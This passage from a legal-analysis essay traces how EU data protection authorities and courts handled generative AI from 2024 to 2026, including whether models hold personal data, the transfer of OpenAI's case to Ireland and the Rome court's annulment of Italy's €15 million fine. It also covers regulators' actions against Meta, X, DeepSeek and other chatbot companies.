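Hamburg's third thesis holds only in the last scenario. In the others, according to the Board, authorities can use their usual corrective powers and even order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. The Board also noted that national rules can matter. Italy's data protection code, for instance, prohibits using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

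### Hamburg and the other German authorities after the Opinion

The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had taken part in the negotiations over the Opinion and admitted in its 2024 annual report that its proposals had not always prevailed. It said that the test for anonymity was demanding and that models did not normally meet it. It thought the Board had in mind specialised systems built on a single model that an authority can largely inspect. It said the Opinion sometimes raised more questions than it answered about current language models.

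A year later Hamburg went further, writing in the HmbBfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026) that the Opinion replaces the impulse of the Hamburg theses, though it didn't say the theses were wrong. Pesch reported that, according to two independent sources, Hamburg had explicitly given up its view at a court hearing in Cologne in May 2025, but Hamburg's own account of the hearing doesn't mention this. Also in May 2025, the authority told Facebook and Instagram users in the HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training data enter a model irrevocably and that nobody can currently remove their influence. A lasting influence isn't necessarily personal data, but the warning fits poorly with the claim that a model keeps nothing about anyone.

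In practice, Hamburg still concentrates on systems. The HmbBfDI argued that all three of the Board's scenarios call for similar safeguards against extraction. It also thought companies could rarely prove that someone else's large language model was lawfully trained, because the data usually come from the open web. In October 2025 it finished assessing LLMoin, a chatbot for public officials, against the Opinion. It accepted filters and a list of blocked terms as ways to honour objections, corrections and erasure requests, partly because only a limited group could use the chatbot. Hamburg could have reached much the same result under its original theses.

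The federal authority held a public consultation on the same question in July and August 2025 and evaluated 30 responses, more than half of them from business. According to Bortnikov and Gosten, one sixth of respondents held that language models are always anonymous, one sixth that they never are, and two thirds that it depends on the risk. The officials said that the first position contradicts the Opinion. The BDI, Germany's main industry federation, took a position close to Hamburg's in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen verhältnismäßig und risikobasiert umsetzen* (2025), stating that language models are not classic databases and store no data. The campaign group D64 (2025) thought that training on personal data at today's scale made anonymity almost impossible.

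Agreement was greater on how to handle erasure, with 76% favouring system-level measures such as filters. In their slides, the officials describe this as treating the symptoms, but also as the only practical option at present. Reliable erasure would mean removing the data from the training set and retraining the model, which many companies would find too expensive.

### Two court rulings and the proposed change to the GDPR

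The EU Court of Justice's judgment of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* bears on whether a language model contains personal data, though the Court has not decided that question. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that coded data aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people they concern. It also held that a personal opinion inherently relates to its author.

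The first point helps companies that use a model under tight controls, because the same parameters might be personal data for one holder and not for another. The second makes Hamburg's narrow reading of "relating" harder to defend. Neither point settles whether a language model contains personal data, since the SRB had ordinary written comments and a key to the codes, which a language model doesn't have.

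On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a copyright case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in answer to simple prompts. The court found that the lyrics were too long for this to be a coincidence and that the models had memorised them. It held that this counted as copying, even though the parameters hold only probabilities. Copyright doesn't depend on whether information relates to a person, so the ruling doesn't refute Hamburg's legal argument. But it rejects the factual premise that a model no longer contains a text once the text has been split into tokens and parameters.

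Legislators may change the rules before the Court of Justice considers the question. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The package would redefine personal data and make it easier to train AI on such data. The HmbBfDI thought the new definition was too fundamental a change for a package meant to reduce bureaucracy, and wanted any special rules for AI to go in the EU's AI Act instead. The DSK, the joint conference of German data protection authorities, was more welcoming. In *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), it supported the aim of greater legal certainty and saw a need for rules on developing, training and running AI models.

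The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data while making AI training easier, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The privacy group noyb objected in *AI* (2026) that the text creates "massive loopholes for AI". GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of the European Parliament. The Council still has to negotiate a final text with the Parliament.

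If the Council's position prevails, companies will have a firmer legal basis for training on a dentist's web page. The dentist's right to have the data erased from the finished model would still depend on whether that model is anonymous under the Board's test.

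## How the cases moved to Ireland and Italy's fine was annulled, 2024 to 2026

On 15 February 2024 the DPC formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's establishment in the EU, which made the DPC its lead authority. Several national authorities gave up their own cases against OpenAI, although the Board's Opinion of December 2024 left it to them to examine each model. The Garante kept part of its case and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine because the case belonged to Ireland.

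### The transfer to Ireland

OpenAI had founded the Irish subsidiary almost eleven months before the DPC recognised it. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reported that OpenAI was moving its European data processing to Ireland to come under the one-stop-shop.

The DPC had already dealt with OpenAI in 2023, when the company reported the March leak to it. On 13 April, the day the Board launched its taskforce, the DPC asked for more information. OpenAI replied two weeks later, according to the company's defence in the 2024 decision of the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali.

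The taskforce addressed the change of authority in a footnote to its May 2024 report. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, it told national authorities to hand their open cases to the lead authority if the infringements were of a "continuing or continuous nature". William Fry described various national investigations as still ongoing at that point.

Some authorities later went further than the footnote required. The Tribunale di Roma found that other authorities had declined competence in favour of the DPC and sent it all the material from their investigations. The court cited three documents OpenAI had filed but named none of the authorities, so the judgment doesn't show whether Spain, France or any of the German states were among them. The only country the court identified as sending material was Italy, and the Garante sent only part of its case.

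### The €15 million fine

The Garante had opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, twenty days before the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland. OpenAI sent a written defence in March and had a hearing in April. On 2 November the Garante's panel imposed the fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. The Garante (2024) announced the outcome in December.

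The decision found five kinds of breach:

| What the Garante found | OpenAI's defence |
|---|---|
| It did not report the March 2023 leak to the Garante | It told the DPC within 72 hours and expected the DPC to share the report |
| It could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it started | The GDPR did not yet apply to its earlier research |
| It told people too little about training | It had published more than 170 posts, papers and other items about AI since 2016, and a pop-up warned users that trainers might read their conversations |
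| It had no system for checking ages | Neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification |
| It did not run the 2023 campaign as ordered | The charge was too indefinite and the Garante had not investigated it properly |

OpenAI's defence on transparency looks weak for people who had never used ChatGPT, because someone whose name appears on a web page has no particular reason to read OpenAI's research papers. Its defence on age checks was stronger, and OpenAI may have won part of that argument. In January the Garante had also charged it under Article 8, on children's consent. OpenAI replied that Article 8 applies only to processing based on consent, and that it had not relied on consent. The court's list of the breaches in the final decision cites more general duties instead of Article 8.

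The charge about legal basis was also narrower than the March 2023 finding, since it concerned only whether OpenAI had chosen a basis in time. The five breaches don't include inaccurate answers, which were another of the original findings.

The Garante kept these five because it considered them finished before 15 February 2024. In its view, the law in force when a company commits a breach also determines who may punish it, and OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time. The Garante referred the infringements it considered ongoing to the DPC, as Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) also describes.

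The failure to report the leak fits this distinction well. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to notify the authority, and the infringement was complete once that time had passed. A defective privacy policy fits less clearly, since it can stay online for months. The Garante avoided some of this difficulty by judging OpenAI's practices as they stood on 30 March 2023, the day of the ban. But assessing the practices as of that date doesn't by itself show that they ended then.

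OpenAI challenged the decision in court, which automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the judge also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million.

### Opinion 8/2019 and the word "mainly"

The GDPR doesn't specify what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case. The French and Swedish authorities had asked the Board in 2019 whether, in this situation, an authority's competence becomes fixed when a complaint arrives, when an investigation starts, when formal proceedings open or only when the authority decides.

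The EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) chose the last of these, so a new establishment can move the case to another authority until there is a final decision. The Board thought the moment of a final decision was easy to identify, and that an authority with the company on its own territory would be better able to enforce its decision. It also wanted to avoid having two authorities claim the lead, or none.

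Under the Opinion, when a company arrives from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), "every pending proceeding" passes to the new lead authority. The change takes effect once the company has demonstrated that it is real. On changes of lead authority, the Board added that the first authority's earlier acts keep their legal basis and that the new authority can use the first one's evidence. The Board also wanted authorities to check that an establishment was lasting, so that companies couldn't create one only on paper to pick their regulator.

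The Garante relied on an earlier paragraph about the Opinion's scope, where the Board wrote that the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A *continuing* infringement is one act or omission that lasts for some time, while a *continuous* infringement consists of several similar acts over a period. The Garante took this to mean that cases about finished infringements did not transfer. OpenAI argued that the transfer covered any case without a final decision.

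### The judgment of 18 March 2026

Judge Damiana Colla accepted OpenAI's argument and annulled the whole decision. She acknowledged that the Opinion isn't binding legislation but treated it as an authoritative guide to the GDPR.

She took "mainly" to indicate only where the problem would arise most often, because a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long infringement than a short one. On her reading, the Board had not meant to exclude finished infringements, which could raise the same problem if the case against the company was pending. The case against OpenAI was pending until November 2024, almost nine months after the DPC became lead authority, so in her view the Garante should have transferred it at once.

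The judge also had a practical objection to the Garante's rule. To decide whether an infringement was finished, a court might have to examine what the company did, and for how long, before it knew whether the authority had any power to act. The rule could also split a case between different authorities, as had happened here.

The Garante had invoked the principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs it. The judge replied that OpenAI's circumstances, not the law, had changed between 2022 and 2024, and that the Opinion dealt with that kind of change.

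She then found that none of the exceptions allowing an authority other than the lead to act applied to the fine. Under those exceptions, another authority can handle a case that concerns only its own country, take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, or step in when the lead authority declines a case.

I think the textual argument is close. The phrase "every pending proceeding" supports the court's reading, and "mainly" leaves room for exceptions. But the Board explained the word by writing that the infringements "need to have been committed over a certain period of time", which does not describe a missed 72-hour deadline well. The taskforce's footnote, which referred to continuing or continuous infringements, also partly supports the Garante. The judge did not discuss the footnote and relied instead on the practice of the authorities that had sent Ireland everything.

 

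The court's practical argument seems stronger to me. Companies and authorities can easily check whether a final decision exists, but they could argue for years about when a defective privacy notice stopped being an infringement.

The judge decided only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds. She did not rule on when the GDPR began to apply to ChatGPT, whether OpenAI should have reported the leak to Italy, or whether it had a legal basis for training in time. She also left open the charges on transparency, age checks and the 2023 campaign, and the size of the fine. Each side had to pay its own costs because the questions were new.

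### Whether Ireland can punish what happened before 2024

In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), on the European Law Blog, the legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the data protection lawyer Giulio Monga object that the court took the case from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country. The conduct the Garante punished dated from before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, and some of it ended before the DPC recognised that establishment. If the DPC can't act on that conduct and no other authority is allowed to, it can't be punished.

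The law firm ADVANT Nctm is calmer in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). It presumes that the DPC will deal with the allegations in cooperation with the other authorities, and describes the file as merely being transferred.

The Opinion gives that view some support. A case opened before a company had an EU establishment must concern things the company did before it had one. The transfer rule would make little sense if the new lead authority had to ignore all of them. But the Board didn't explain how the rule applies to an infringement that had already ended, and it can't give the DPC a power that the GDPR withholds.

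Like every other national authority, the DPC also had ordinary competence over ChatGPT in its own country from the beginning. So even on Christakis and Monga's reading of the lead authority's role, it should be able to deal with early breaches that affected people in Ireland. That wouldn't help the 440 people in Italy whom the leak may have affected. If the DPC declined the case, one of the exceptions the judge listed might let the Garante act again, but she had no reason to examine how that would work after an annulment.

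Christakis and Monga think the question may need to go to the EU Court of Justice. This seems sensible, since a judge in Rome can't settle the DPC's powers for the whole EU.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* draws the broader lesson from their argument that a foreign company could launch without an EU office, wait for national authorities to investigate, and then set up in the country whose regulator it prefers. The rule does create that incentive. OpenAI's history is weaker evidence of such a plan, because the company told the Garante that it had been working on the Irish subsidiary before the leak. The requirement of a real and lasting establishment also makes such a plan harder to carry out, if authorities check.

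### Dixon's prediction after the judgment

An appeal would go to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court. PPC Land wrote in June 2026 that the Garante might still appeal, and ADVANT Nctm wrote on 17 June that the judgment had ended the Italian part of the case "for now". Neither reported an appeal. On its website, the Garante describes the annulled decision as "temporarily removed".

The judge annulled the 2024 fine, not the 2023 ban, so the judgment does not vindicate Helen Dixon's warning in April 2023 against bans that wouldn't stand up. OpenAI never challenged the ban in court, so no judge tested whether the Garante had enough evidence or whether such a severe measure was proportionate. The judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its formal proceedings in January 2024, before the DPC became lead authority. By that reasoning, the Garante was also competent to impose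 the ban in March 2023.

Her list of exceptions allows similar measures today. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, an authority that isn't the lead can impose an urgent provisional measure on its own territory for up to three months. It would have to show real urgency, and the Garante's very short 2023 order might not have met that requirement.

The judgment supports a narrower criticism of the Garante. The Garante had OpenAI's answers to its second set of questions by 20 November 2023 but didn't reach a final decision before 15 February 2024. If it had decided by then, OpenAI could not have won on the transfer of competence. The Garante had imposed the ban very quickly but then took nineteen months to decide on the fine.

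### Ireland's dealings with Meta and X

In its later work on AI, the DPC was willing to ask a company to stop. In June 2024 it asked Meta to delay training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, and Meta paused the plan. The DPC allowed the training to go ahead in May 2025, after Meta had given people more notice and an easier way to object. It also required Meta to report back on how well the safeguards worked.

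In August 2024 the DPC went further against X, formerly Twitter, by asking Ireland's High Court to stop it using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. This was the first time the DPC had used that power as a lead authority. X agreed within days to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. The case ended in September when X made the commitment permanent.

Like the Garante in 2023, the DPC intervened before completing a full investigation. But the DPC targeted the training data, and people could keep using Grok. It also obtained a commitment from the company instead of imposing its own ban, so the High Court never had to decide whether the training was lawful.

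That question came back in April 2025, when the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok. In February 2026 it opened another into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok. In all these cases the DPC was the lead authority, as it had been when it delayed Google's Bard in 2023. It could act for the whole EU, and a company that resisted would not have been able to turn to a more lenient regulator.

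The DPC's handling of OpenAI has produced much less in public. PPC Land reported in June 2026 that the Italian decision was still the only final one on the launch of a generative AI service. It also reported that Germany, France, Spain and Italy had formally expressed concern about Ireland's enforcement record, and cited noyb's figure that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had nominally imposed on large companies. That figure is a poor measure of how well the DPC investigates, since companies can delay payment for years by appealing, but it helps explain why critics see a transfer to Dublin as more than a formality.

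### Italy's cases against DeepSeek and other chatbots

The Garante kept using bans. On 28 January 2025 it asked the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

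The order resembled the ChatGPT ban, except that the Garante asked its questions before acting. Two days was still a very short time for an answer, but the companies' reply, unlike OpenAI's in 2023, gave the Garante little reason to expect cooperation.

Other authorities again mostly began by asking questions. The DPC asked DeepSeek for information in January 2025, and the CNIL announced that it would question the company too. In February the Board widened the ChatGPT taskforce's remit to cover AI enforcement in general. In June, however, Berlin's commissioner reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, leaving the two companies to decide whether to remove them. She considered DeepSeek's transfers of user data to China unlawful, and the company had not complied with her request to fix the transfers or withdraw its apps.

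The Garante continued to impose fines. In April 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It had temporarily banned Replika in February 2023, almost two months before it banned ChatGPT. Luka has challenged the fine in court, according to a note on the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Because of this fine, Christakis and Monga's description of the OpenAI penalty as the only GDPR fine on a generative AI launch has to be read narrowly. In July 2026, four months after losing in Rome, the Garante fined another American chatbot company, Character.AI.

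DeepSeek remained in the position OpenAI had been in before February 2024, with no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority. Christakis and Monga counted a dozen European authorities investigating it in parallel. If DeepSeek opened a genuine EU establishment and had it recognised a month before any of those authorities reached a final decision, all twelve would have to hand over their cases under the reasoning of the Rome judgment.
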